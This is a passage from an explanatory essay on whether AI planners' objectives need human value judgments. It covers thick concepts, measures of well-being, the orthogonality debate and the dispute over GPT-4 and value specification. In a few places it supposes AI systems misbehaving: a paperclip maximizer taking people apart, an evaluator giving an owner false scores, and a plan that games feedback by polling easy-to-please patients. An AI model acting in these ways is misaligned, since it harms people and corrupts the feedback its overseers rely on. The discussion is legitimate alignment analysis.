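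In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let whoever acts on them weigh the possible mistakes. Planners already work this way. When the penalty for a crash changed, the drone used the same forecasts but chose a different route. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and objected that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability.

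Limited capacity creates a further problem for Jeffrey's reply, even if every reported probability is honest. Suppose a robot's predictor forecasts whether a cup will fall off a shelf and whether some papers will blow away. The cup falls 40% of the time if the shelf is wet and never if it is dry. The papers blow away 80% of the time if the window is open and never if it is closed. The shelf is wet half the time and, independently, the window is open half the time. The predictor is so small that it can use only one of these two facts:

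| Fact used | Forecast for the cup (wet / dry) | Forecast for the papers (open / closed) | Expected squared error, both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 20% / 20% | 80% / 0% | 0.24 |
| Shelf | 40% / 0% | 40% / 40% | 0.36 |

Training that counts both errors equally will select the window. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, since the cup does fall in 20% of all cases. But if putting the cup on the shelf is worth 3 points and a fall loses 10, the robot will calculate an expected loss of 2 points from falls and always use the shelf, even when it is wet and the true expected loss is 4.

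Jeffrey would leave the stakes to the owner, but she can't correct this by changing them. If she sets the penalty for a fall above 15 points, the robot will stop using the shelf altogether, even when it is dry and safe. No penalty makes it avoid the shelf only when it is wet. Someone would have to change the training instead, by weighting errors about the cup more than four times as heavily as errors about the papers. Equal weights are also a choice, and they suit an owner who cares more about the papers.

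In a related result, Grimm and colleagues prove that when models of a given kind can't represent everything, the one that makes the data most likely may give wrong values for the chosen policies and functions, even though another of them would give exactly the right ones.

A defender of Jeffrey could answer that values affected only the choice of what to predict, which almost everyone accepts in science, and that nobody slanted the 20% figure. This is a fair defence against the charge of bias, but the predictor still works badly for the owner of the cup. A predictor large enough to use both facts would remove this particular conflict. With a smaller one, designers can at least make the choice visible by reporting the error on each variable separately instead of one total, as Wang and colleagues recommend. The owner would then see that the forecasts for her cup are no better than always giving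 the average.

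## Does describing an outcome in human terms require a value judgment?

Suppose a predictor were large enough to forecast everything that happens in a building, down to every movement and word. If the building is a factory and the goal is more paperclips, the evaluator can count them. The owner could settle odd cases, such as a clip too small to hold paper, with a short rule, and probably wouldn't care much which rule.

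Now suppose the building is a hospital and the goal is "patients are treated with dignity". The owner might begin with a checklist that requires staff to close the curtain before washing a patient, ask before touching, and use surnames. But a confused patient may find the closed curtain frightening, and someone who has been on the ward for months may find "Mrs Larsen" cold. One nurse might feed soup to a man with shaking hands so that his shirt stays clean, while another might let him feed himself and spill it. The forecast can include every detail of both meals and still leave open which nurse treats him with more dignity.

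### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call concepts such as cruel, courageous and selfish thick concepts, a name that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much. Calling an act selfish normally criticizes it and also describes the person as putting their own interests ahead of other people's. Similarly, "treated with dignity" normally expresses praise, but only for certain kinds of treatment.

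If every thick concept followed from some neutral description, a designer could make dignity a goal by writing down that description, just as they could with the number of paperclips. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that "rude" works this way, because anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Critics reply that by the same reasoning, anyone who recognizes an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd. Foot's description would also be of little practical help to a planner's designer, because a lack of respect is hardly easier to find in a forecast of movements and words than rudeness is.

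John McDowell argued in 1981 that the search for neutral descriptions of evaluative concepts can fail in principle. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs his central thought experiment, in which an outsider watches a community that admires some virtue. The outsider doesn't share the admiration or try to make sense of it. If the concept of that virtue were a neutral description plus approval, the outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts the community would praise. McDowell finds it implausible that this would always work, so he concludes that some of these concepts can't be separated into a neutral description and an attitude.

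The usual explanation for the outsider's failure is that thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they cover have nothing in common that someone without the concept could recognize. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two examples. Margaret Little says it can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a friend off a guest list by mistake, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, or it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

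Shapelessness is compatible with a principle that most philosophers accept, that two situations can't differ in value without also differing in some neutral respect. If $N(x)$ is the complete neutral description of an outcome $x$, the principle guarantees that some function $g$ gives the right verdict every time:

$$\text{cruel}(x) = g(N(x)) \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

The same condition determined which goals a cleaning robot's objective could express in terms of images. Even a shapeless concept meets it if the forecasts are complete. But $g$ may be only an endless list of cases. An evaluator has to judge plans that nobody has labelled, and if the labelled cases don't resemble one another in neutral terms, a system that compares only neutral features has no basis for extending the list.

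If McDowell's argument is right, no checklist of neutral features is enough for a planner, and a classifier that relies on neutral similarity will eventually misjudge new cases. The argument does not imply that the evaluator must share the community's values. Williams, who took up the argument, accepted that an observer can predict how people use a concept without sharing their values, but thought the observer must "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". Blomberg objects that it isn't clear how grasping that point differs from accepting the evaluation. The next section considers whether a machine could do the first without the second.

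### Separating the description from the attitude

R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's main targets, thought that the outsider would succeed. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognize the qualities that lead people to call someone kind but doesn't value them. If someone new has very similar qualities, the hard-bitten person can predict that others will call the newcomer kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes what he needs to prove, because McDowell denies that those qualities are always purely descriptive.

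If Hare is right, an evaluator can have two separate parts. For example, it could have a classifier that determines whether an outcome is chaste in the descriptive sense, and a number for how much the owner values chastity. An owner who admires chastity and one who objects to it as an ideal could use the same classifier with different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes similar views in the philosophy of language, called "pragmatic" theories, on which the praise comes from how people use a word like "chaste", not from what makes it true of someone.

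Simon Blackburn also separates attitude from description, for a moral reason. He says that people who call adult women "cute" are responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticize that response, we must be able to name the appearance and the attitude separately. A designer would have the same reason to want an evaluator in two parts, since she could then see what it rewards and change the score. But Blackburn doesn't think the things a concept applies to always share a neutral feature. On Blomberg's reading, he regards "funny" and "gross" as "shapeless", meaning they lack such a feature, but thinks "cruel" and "courageous" have one. He also expects most concepts to have one, because that makes them easier to teach.

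In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept that nobody can tell what falls under the important thick concepts without making evaluations, but deny that this means the concepts cannot be separated into description and evaluation. They propose two ways to separate them, one of which treats the description as incomplete. On this analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good because of some feature it has as a distribution, without specifying which feature. An egalitarian who thinks the feature is equality and someone who thinks it is that people get what they deserve are therefore using the same concept, even though they disagree about what is good.

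Some descriptions in human terms include a value judgment. A courageous act involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because they were protecting something of great value, but someone who risks death to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. We can't tell which acts are courageous without knowing which goals are worth the risk.

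Elstein and Hurka's example of nepotism, which they describe as caring more about your own children's happiness, compared with that of strangers, than is appropriate, is easy to turn into an objective. Suppose a predictor forecasts that an official will give her child's happiness 20 times as much weight as a stranger's. This is nepotism if the appropriate ratio is 10, but not if it is 30. The predictor supplies the 20, but someone has to specify the appropriate ratio. The evaluator then only has to compare the two numbers.

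On this account, someone has to judge what is good, but the machine can calculate the rest. Changing the owner's values is also more complicated than on Hare's account. A new owner can't keep the old classifier and change only the score, because her values also affect which acts count as nepotism. In the hospital, an owner would have to say how much independence matters compared with a clean shirt before the evaluator could identify which nurse was treating the man with dignity. Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses only as sketches, and a full analysis of dignity might need many such judgments.

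### Learning the pattern without a definition

An evaluator may not need an analysis of a term if it can learn the term from examples. People learned to recognize water long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses this comparison to point out that a neutral description could cover the same things as "chaste" without being part of its meaning. A classifier might find such a description even if no speaker could state it, but shapelessness implies that none exists.

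In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson and colleagues (2000) describe how strongly moral judgments depend on descriptive information. We may judge an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again if many more people died as a result. They argue that shapelessness, the view that the acts a moral term applies to share no descriptive pattern, conflicts with the platitude that concepts apply because of how things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness.

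According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy has argued that a natural creature could learn to apply a shapeless concept, as shown by connectionist models, which are simple neural networks, and by theories of concepts based on typical examples. Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has much to do with value. It may be impossible to say which experiences are painful without using the concept of pain, but "painful" isn't an evaluative term. Philosophers have also struggled to define "horse" and "red". If he is right, the failure of checklists for dignity shows that an evaluator needs to learn the concept itself, as it would for horses, but doesn't show that learning it requires a value judgment.

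This is probably the strongest reply if the aim is to build an evaluator, although the success of language models doesn't prove it. A language model that correctly sorts acts into cruel and kind isn't McDowell's outsider, because it was trained on a great deal of writing in which people explain why they admire or condemn things. A closer test would be to train a model only on video, give it labelled examples of dignified treatment, and see how it labels new kinds of cases.

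A learner can also predict how a community uses a word and still be wrong about what the word applies to. Väyrynen notes that even people who fully understand a concept can misapply it. If the staff of one ward sincerely describe tying confused patients to their chairs as "keeping them dignified", an evaluator that learns from their labels will reward the practice. Someone therefore has to judge whose labels to trust, even if the evaluator only copies a pattern.

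### Where a category ends

The carbon-14 question from the section on changing models shows that a goal about diamonds can require a decision its author never foresaw. Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Suppose we used to value whole human minds and then learned that minds are made of parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts, including empathy and the ability to plan, but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases.

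We can know all the facts about chimpanzees' brains and abilities and still not know whether to count them as persons. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will include chimpanzees or leave them out, so whoever writes it is making a judgment about how much they matter, though the writer may think of it as a technical update.

A planner can make a decision about what counts as a person far more important than it looked. Suppose its objective is to support as many happy persons as possible, and the same money can support 100 humans or 400 chimpanzees. If each chimpanzee counts as a third of a person, the chimpanzees score about 133 and the planner spends everything on them. If each counts as a fifth, they score 80 and the planner spends everything on humans, even though its forecasts are the same.

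This argument shows that the goal was underspecified and that someone has to complete it, but it doesn't have to be the machine. Arbital suggests separating the easy part, such as recognizing ordinary carbon-12, from the edge cases, which a system could identify and refer to a person. That works only if the system can recognize edge cases and the person has time to answer before the planner acts.

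### Which differences make two outcomes distinct

The planning rule at the start of this explanation adds up scores over outcomes, so someone must first decide when two possibilities count as the same outcome. The philosopher John Broome has argued that this decision depends on what it is reasonable to care about.

In one of John Broome's examples, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, so no set of scores for the three options can represent them.

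Maurice could reply that there are four outcomes, because staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly and staying at home after turning down Rome is not. With "home" split in two, his preferences no longer form a circle. But if any difference could split an outcome, anyone could defend any pattern of choices this way, for instance by saying that it matters to them whether the name of the option they turned down began with the letter R. Broome therefore treats outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it reasonable to prefer one to the other.

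Ann and Ben share a robot that can clean only one of their bedrooms. If the score depends only on which room gets cleaned, it can't make the robot prefer a coin toss to choosing a room itself. But if the outcome also includes how the robot chose, a clean room can score 1 after a fair toss and 0.8 without one. The planner can then pursue fairness by maximizing expected score, though someone had to decide that a fair procedure is worth having.

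An engineer doesn't always have to settle Broome's question in advance. The predictor can keep every difference it is able to forecast, and the objective can give equal scores to outcomes that differ only in unimportant ways. The judgment about what matters then goes into the scores, where the owner can see it.

The value judgment is harder to postpone when a program tries to infer someone's goals from their choices. If the program treats every difference as potentially important, it can learn almost nothing from Maurice's choices about what he would do next. If it ignores how he came to stay at home, it will conclude that he is inconsistent. The programmer has to make some assumption about which differences a person might reasonably care about, although the program only has to apply it.

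### What "a good picnic" contains

The statistician Leonard Savage described a related difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). People make decisions using simplified descriptions, which he called small worlds, that leave out most of what could happen. An outcome that looks definite in a small world is really a gamble over more detailed outcomes. A picnic, for example, may be dry or wet, and the guests may get on well or quarrel.

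Suppose a dry picnic is worth 10 to the owner and a wet one 2, and that three quarters of past picnics were dry. The average picnic was worth 8, so a designer gives the outcome "picnic" a score of 8. The planner can choose between a picnic on the beach, a picnic on a hill, and a museum visit worth 7:

| | Chance of staying dry | True expected value | Score in the small world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic on the beach | 0.9 | 9.2 | 8 |
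| Picnic on the hill | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Museum | – | 7 | 7 |

If the beach is closed, the planner chooses the hill over the museum, even though the museum is better. A single score for "picnic" is safe only if every plan that leads to a picnic leads to the same proportion of dry and wet picnics, or if the owner doesn't care about rain.

Forecasting "a good picnic" would not avoid the problem, because the forecast would then depend on what the owner considers good. If the beach has a 10% chance of rain, an owner who hates rain has a 90% chance of a good picnic there, while one who doesn't mind it has a 100% chance. A variable called "good picnic" therefore puts part of the owner's evaluation into the predictor, where she may not think to look for it.

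A designer can forecast the weather instead, but "a dry picnic" is also a gamble, since the guests may quarrel. The description has to stop somewhere, and it makes sense to stop where the remaining differences no longer matter much or are equally likely under every plan. Deciding where that is takes at least a rough idea of the owner's values. Savage admitted he had no general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice might come down to judgment and experience. His argument requires somebody to use such judgment when setting up the problem, after which the planner needs only probabilities and scores.

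### Forecasts about well-being

Some scientific findings already contain variables like "a good picnic". Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls these findings mixed claims, which are empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. Her examples include the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being, and she mentions dignity at work as another such variable.

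Rudner and Douglas described inductive risk, where values affect how much evidence a scientist demands. Mixed claims involve values in a different way, because even with unlimited evidence about commuting, researchers would still have to decide what well-being is. Psychologists use three main definitions: having more pleasant than unpleasant emotions, being satisfied with one's life, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

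The definition of well-being limits what a study can find. Alexandrova points out that if a study measures well-being by pleasant emotions, it can't find that a tortured artist is doing well, however much she endorses her life. Suppose a planner could move this artist into a cheerful office job that she would regard as a waste of her talent. A predictor that measures well-being by emotions would forecast a rise, while one that uses life satisfaction would forecast a fall, even if both make the same predictions about what she will do, say and feel.

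The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could keep value judgments out of their work. He distinguished appraising, or endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating, or measuring how far something has the features the ideal specifies. On Alexandrova's reading, a scientist who follows Nagel would report only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, the office job lowers it." A predictor can easily do this by forecasting all three measures, so that the owner can choose between them.

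Alexandrova thinks the separation fails in practice. Scientists can't just adopt the public's definition, because the public disagrees. They can't study every definition either. Traditions outside psychology have equated well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state, and choosing which definitions to study requires a value judgment. They also can't have philosophers choose a definition at the start and then proceed neutrally, because new choices keep coming up. A study of children's well-being, for example, has to say which kinds of parental involvement are healthy.

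She also argues that scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what had happened to orphans in institutions. An owner who fixes a planner's definition of well-being before seeing any forecasts gives up the chance to learn this way.

These are good reasons not to expect people to specify all the values at once. They show that people have to keep making value judgments, not that a machine has to make them. But a machine may end up making them by default. If a language model labels the training data and nobody has told it which kinds of parental involvement are healthy, it will apply some standard anyway, and the predictor will learn that standard.

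Alexandrova calls two of the dangers imposition and inattention. Imposition means building in a view of well-being that the people concerned have good reason to reject. Inattention means failing to notice a value judgment. A British Treasury economist once told a civil servant Alexandrova knew, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An engineer who names a variable "well-being" and trains it on survey answers could make the same mistake.

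She proposes three rules: uncover the value judgments in the methods and measures, check whether the result depends on the disputed ones, and consult the people affected. A planner is well suited to the second because it can score the same candidate plans under each definition. If shortening everyone's commute comes out best under all three definitions, nobody has to choose between them. The definitions give different answers for the artist, who is the obvious person to consult.

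## Can a system judge by human values without holding them?

A food critic who hates liquorice can learn to predict which of two brands its fans will prefer. She can also judge for herself which is better made, and she can do both without wanting to eat either. Similarly, a planner's evaluator might predict how people would judge an outcome, make its own judgment, or be motivated by that judgment, and it may not need to do all three.

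In the hospital example, a system that only predicts might forecast that 70 out of 100 patients would find it more dignified to let the man with shaking hands feed himself. A system that judges would work out whether this is more dignified, and might conclude that the 70 patients were wrong. If it also cared about his dignity, its answer would affect what it tried to bring about.

People can have the first two abilities without the last. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung describes amoralists, who may write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. He suggests that psychopaths might be real examples.

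In Armstrong's argument from oracles, the system that judged the oracle's answers already had G as its own goal. If accurate predictions are enough, a planner could pursue G using an evaluator that has no goal of its own.

### Approval as a question of fact

In his defence of the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produces many. These are questions of fact, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well.

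The argument draws on David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Hume thought nobody could make this step without assuming some "ought" at the start. Yudkowsky needs only a weaker point, that we can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it would be better to go outside. On his account, an agent that takes a person apart to make paperclips considers only how many paperclips each action yields. It doesn't disagree with us about the value of human life, because it never considers that question.

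"What would these people approve?" is a question of fact too. Yudkowsky allows that a paperclip maximizer could predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about value. A planner could use such predictions as its objective:

$$U(o) = P(\text{approval} \mid o, \text{group}, \text{conditions})$$

The group might be the patients, their relatives or the nurses. The conditions include what these people see of the outcome $o$ and how long they think about it. Once a designer has chosen both, the correct score for an outcome doesn't depend on what the evaluator wants. But the choice is a value judgment. If 70% of patients and only 40% of relatives would approve of the spilled soup, a perfect predictor can predict both numbers but can't determine which one the hospital should use.

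Yudkowsky also considers whether his arguments prove too much. If the huge variety of possible minds shows that some of them want paperclips, it might equally show that some believe 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those minds to reason badly. He replies that preferences aren't a property of matter the way charge is, so a designer can change how an agent ranks actions without affecting its predictions about quarks. A designer can't change an agent's arithmetic without damaging the rest of its reasoning. The reply applies well to the planners described here, since an engineer can replace the objective without changing the predictor.

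### The cost of evaluating

Yudkowsky limits the thesis to goals an agent can feasibly compute. Nobody could make a cryptographic hash of the state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible, however much they were paid, so the thesis doesn't imply that an agent could be good at it. Armstrong's condition of "feasible complexity" excludes similar goals. The computation needed to evaluate outcomes therefore counts as part of the goal.

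Suppose a hospital asks a planner for whatever plan a panel of patients would approve after a week's discussion. Scoring 9,000 plans one after another would take more than 170 years of discussion. If a model predicts each verdict in a second, the search takes two and a half hours. But the hospital can hold only a few real discussions, so it has little evidence that the predictions match the verdicts the panel would reach.

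Christiano's worry about which goals would stay stable suggests that the thesis may fail for human values sooner than for paperclips. If it does hold, an evaluator can score outcomes by human approval without sharing human values, but the thesis doesn't imply that those scores are as easy to compute or as accurate as a count of paperclips.

### Would an intelligent system reconsider its goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, so it can go with any goal. General intelligence covers every human ability, including ethical reasoning. They argue that a superintelligence with general intelligence should therefore see that turning everyone into paperclips is wrong, and change its goal. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument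 and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent Go player. People who see such a system as a threat readily imagine it robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. They find it arbitrary to assume that it would stop thinking just before it questioned its goal.

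Häggström agrees that such a system could reflect on its goal. But to revise the goal, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips, and usually it would not. He describes one exception, in which switching would produce more paperclips because a more powerful AI system promises to maintain a mountain of them if the maximizer switches and to destroy the mountain if it refuses.

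He admits that this reply fails if three disputed views are all correct: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. The reply assumes that a superintelligence can keep paperclips as its final goal, and it could not if all three views were correct. Häggström is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out.

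Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. They accept that some people talk like experts on morality and feel nothing, but say these people aren't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because they use "ought" only to report what others would call right. Dung answers that a superintelligence could similarly state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. These philosophers would say its statement was not a sincere moral judgment, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

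The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a different connection, partly on evidence about psychopaths. Learning to respond to morally relevant features and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other, so a system that became very intelligent would usually acquire moral abilities as well. Dung replies that having moral abilities is different from having moral goals. He thinks current AI research gives some support for orthogonality, because engineers can train capable systems on very different rewards, including a video-game score. He leaves open whether very general abilities can also develop under almost any reward.

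Dung's worry about agents doesn't apply to an evaluator. The planner uses only the evaluator's score, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluator sincerely judges an outcome cruel or merely applies the word as people would. If understanding cruelty did bring a desire to prevent it, an evaluator might have a motive to give a cruel owner false scores.

### Goals that someone has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even "maximize paperclips" is incomplete. The goal doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that snap on first use, or clips in a world where no paper or people remain. These cases hardly matter in an office, but they could determine what a powerful planner does. For example, if clips 20 nanometres long count, one ordinary 3-centimetre clip contains enough metal for about three billion billion of them.

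Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the system would have to learn its final goal. This leads to a puzzle that he traces to Hume. If the system changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper standard, so that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system hasn't learned anything.

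Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. The system adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, much as people gradually work out what they mean by wanting to be happy. He then tries to show that this leads toward ethics:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants.
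3. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, between its earlier selves and the people who designed it, so their goals bear on its own.
4. The designers' goals are connected in the same way to everyone else's.
5. The system therefore has to make its goal fit with everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

A paperclip maximizer that reasoned in this way would make useful paperclips. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, since every step of his argument has to be correct. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making copies of one clip with a given alloy, shape and size.

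The fourth step is probably the weakest. A system can ask its designer what "paperclip" means without giving any weight to what strangers want, just as a tailor can ask a customer what she means by "formal".

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses another answer to the puzzle, which he takes from Bostrom. Suppose a system has the goal of realizing the values described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the system's beliefs about it do. An evaluator that predicts approval could work the same way. If $U_i$ is one theory of what the patients want and $p_i$ the probability that it is right, the evaluator can score an outcome with the average

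$$\hat U(o) = \sum_i p_i\, U_i(o).$$

If the evaluator assigns an 80% probability to the theory that the patients care most about independence and 20% to the theory that they care most about clean clothes, it scores each meal under both theories and weights the scores by those probabilities. Learning more about the patients changes the probabilities. The evaluator can fill in the details of the goal without any ethical reasoning of its own, as long as the patients' views settle those details.

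A system that learns its goal in this way may have an incentive to adjust its desires to suit the world. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, which adjusts beliefs to suit desires. For example, if the evaluator keeps learning from patients while the planner acts, a plan could score well by collecting feedback mainly from patients who are easy to please. Fixing the evaluator before the search begins prevents this, but then the evaluator can't learn from what happens.

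### Outcomes that nobody has judged

People never get to show what they think of most possible outcomes. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting these views from a limited sample the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the man wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

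He argues that many values can be calculated from others in this way. Suppose Miriam has no interest in vaccination except that it protects her from flu. Its value to her is then

$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = \big[P(\text{flu} \mid \text{not vaccinated}) - P(\text{flu} \mid \text{vaccinated})\big] \times L,$$

where $L$ is how much worse she finds having flu than not having it. If vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%, and $L$ is 100, it is worth 6 points to her. An evaluator can use the same reasoning for a catastrophe without precedent, because the catastrophe would destroy many things that people are known to value.

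The probabilities in the formula are Miriam's own, and she may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx mentions a man who values smoking only because he believes it is almost harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. Whether the man approves of smoking is a question of fact, and so is whether he would approve if he knew the risks. The answers differ, and a designer has to choose which to use as the score.

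Some outcomes may be too strange for this kind of inference. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent system to have options that humans could not have dreamed of and that fit our concepts awkwardly at best. He points out that no human can give a direct example. People may have no settled view of such an option, and whether they approve might depend on how someone describes it. The designer would then have to fix the description before there was a single fact about their approval to predict.

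Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that AI systems should follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths or sadists. An evaluator could predict a sadist's approval perfectly, so making its predictions more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection.

### The dispute about GPT-4

Since 2023, AI safety researchers have disagreed about how much language models have helped with specifying human values. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished understanding human values from providing a function that people can use to evaluate any outcome. A system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 openly gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people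 would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected the function itself to be hard to specify. He wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand them. He quoted Soares, who wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares had once described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to make that kind of mistake. He based his comparison with ordinary people on experience with GPT-4, not on a controlled test, though he offered to bet on it.

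Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, and getting it into the predictive model isn't enough. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are a real improvement even though friction was never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was responding to.

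Soares wrote that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". A model may correctly answer what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but in his view, answering ethical dilemmas about as well as a human does not identify those concepts.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that training for general ability tends to correct a system's mistakes about facts but not its wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably do badly in other fields too, whereas one that doesn't care about human welfare can still be excellent at astrophysics. He concluded that giving a system the right preferences takes separate, targeted work, which is harder when the values are complex. Another commenter objected that engineers can penalize bad behaviour in training as easily as false statements. Bensinger replied that a system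 might want only to calculate digits of pi but believe that making diamonds would help it do so. Training that rewards diamonds would not distinguish this system from one that wants diamonds.

One participant summarized Barnett's position as the claim that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by calling GPT and asking what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves part of the problem. Others thought this comparison was unfair to language models, because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a model built into the system could share everything the system knows.

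The objections differ in how much they matter for a planner with a separate objective. CEM optimizes only the score it is given, so an engineer with a good value function can use it as the score directly, without having to instill those values in the search. Barnett's function would supply the missing objective. Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's problem returns if the evaluator has aims of its own, or if engineers replace the search with a trained agent. Soares's objection applies in full, because an evaluator that agrees with people about everyday dilemmas may badly overrate some of the strange outcomes that a long search finds.

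A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his wording but had not changed his mind. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what their users mean and rarely follow instructions to absurd extremes. The wider argument continued in November 2025, when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position in between. It gives AI systems with strange, inhuman motives a better chance of being safe than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but treats relying on such systems to turn down power once they are smarter than humans as extremely dangerous.

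### Inferring values from choices

A model that knows what people generally approve of may still misread one particular owner. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to specialize in family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has noticed only the specialty will recommend family doctors.

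To test nine language models for this kind of mistake, they showed each model a list of up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. In every choice, a moral value and a superficial feature went together. The test question then separated them:

| | Option the user chose, or that fits the value | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
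| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

The models had to predict which option the user would choose. They followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers, and all nine models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Longer lists of past choices made almost no difference. In three of five pairs of models from the same family, the larger one did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features in their reasoning. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%.

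The low scores partly result from the design. The past choices fit both explanations equally well, just as the easy cases in the vault example fit both reporters, so predicting from the style of language doesn't contradict any evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case and accept that the value isn't always the reasonable basis for a prediction. The result with explicit instructions is harder to attribute to the design, because those instructions removed the ambiguity.

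People who knew the user's value picked the matching option 91% of the time. But they did not take the models' test, so the study doesn't show that people would have inferred the value better. The models also did well when the prompt stated which values the options represented, so their difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from examples. All nine models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

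This counts against letting an evaluator infer its goal from an owner's past choices, but much less against stating the goal in words. For example, a patient who wants doctors to explain the options should include that in the stated goal.

### The neutrality a planner needs

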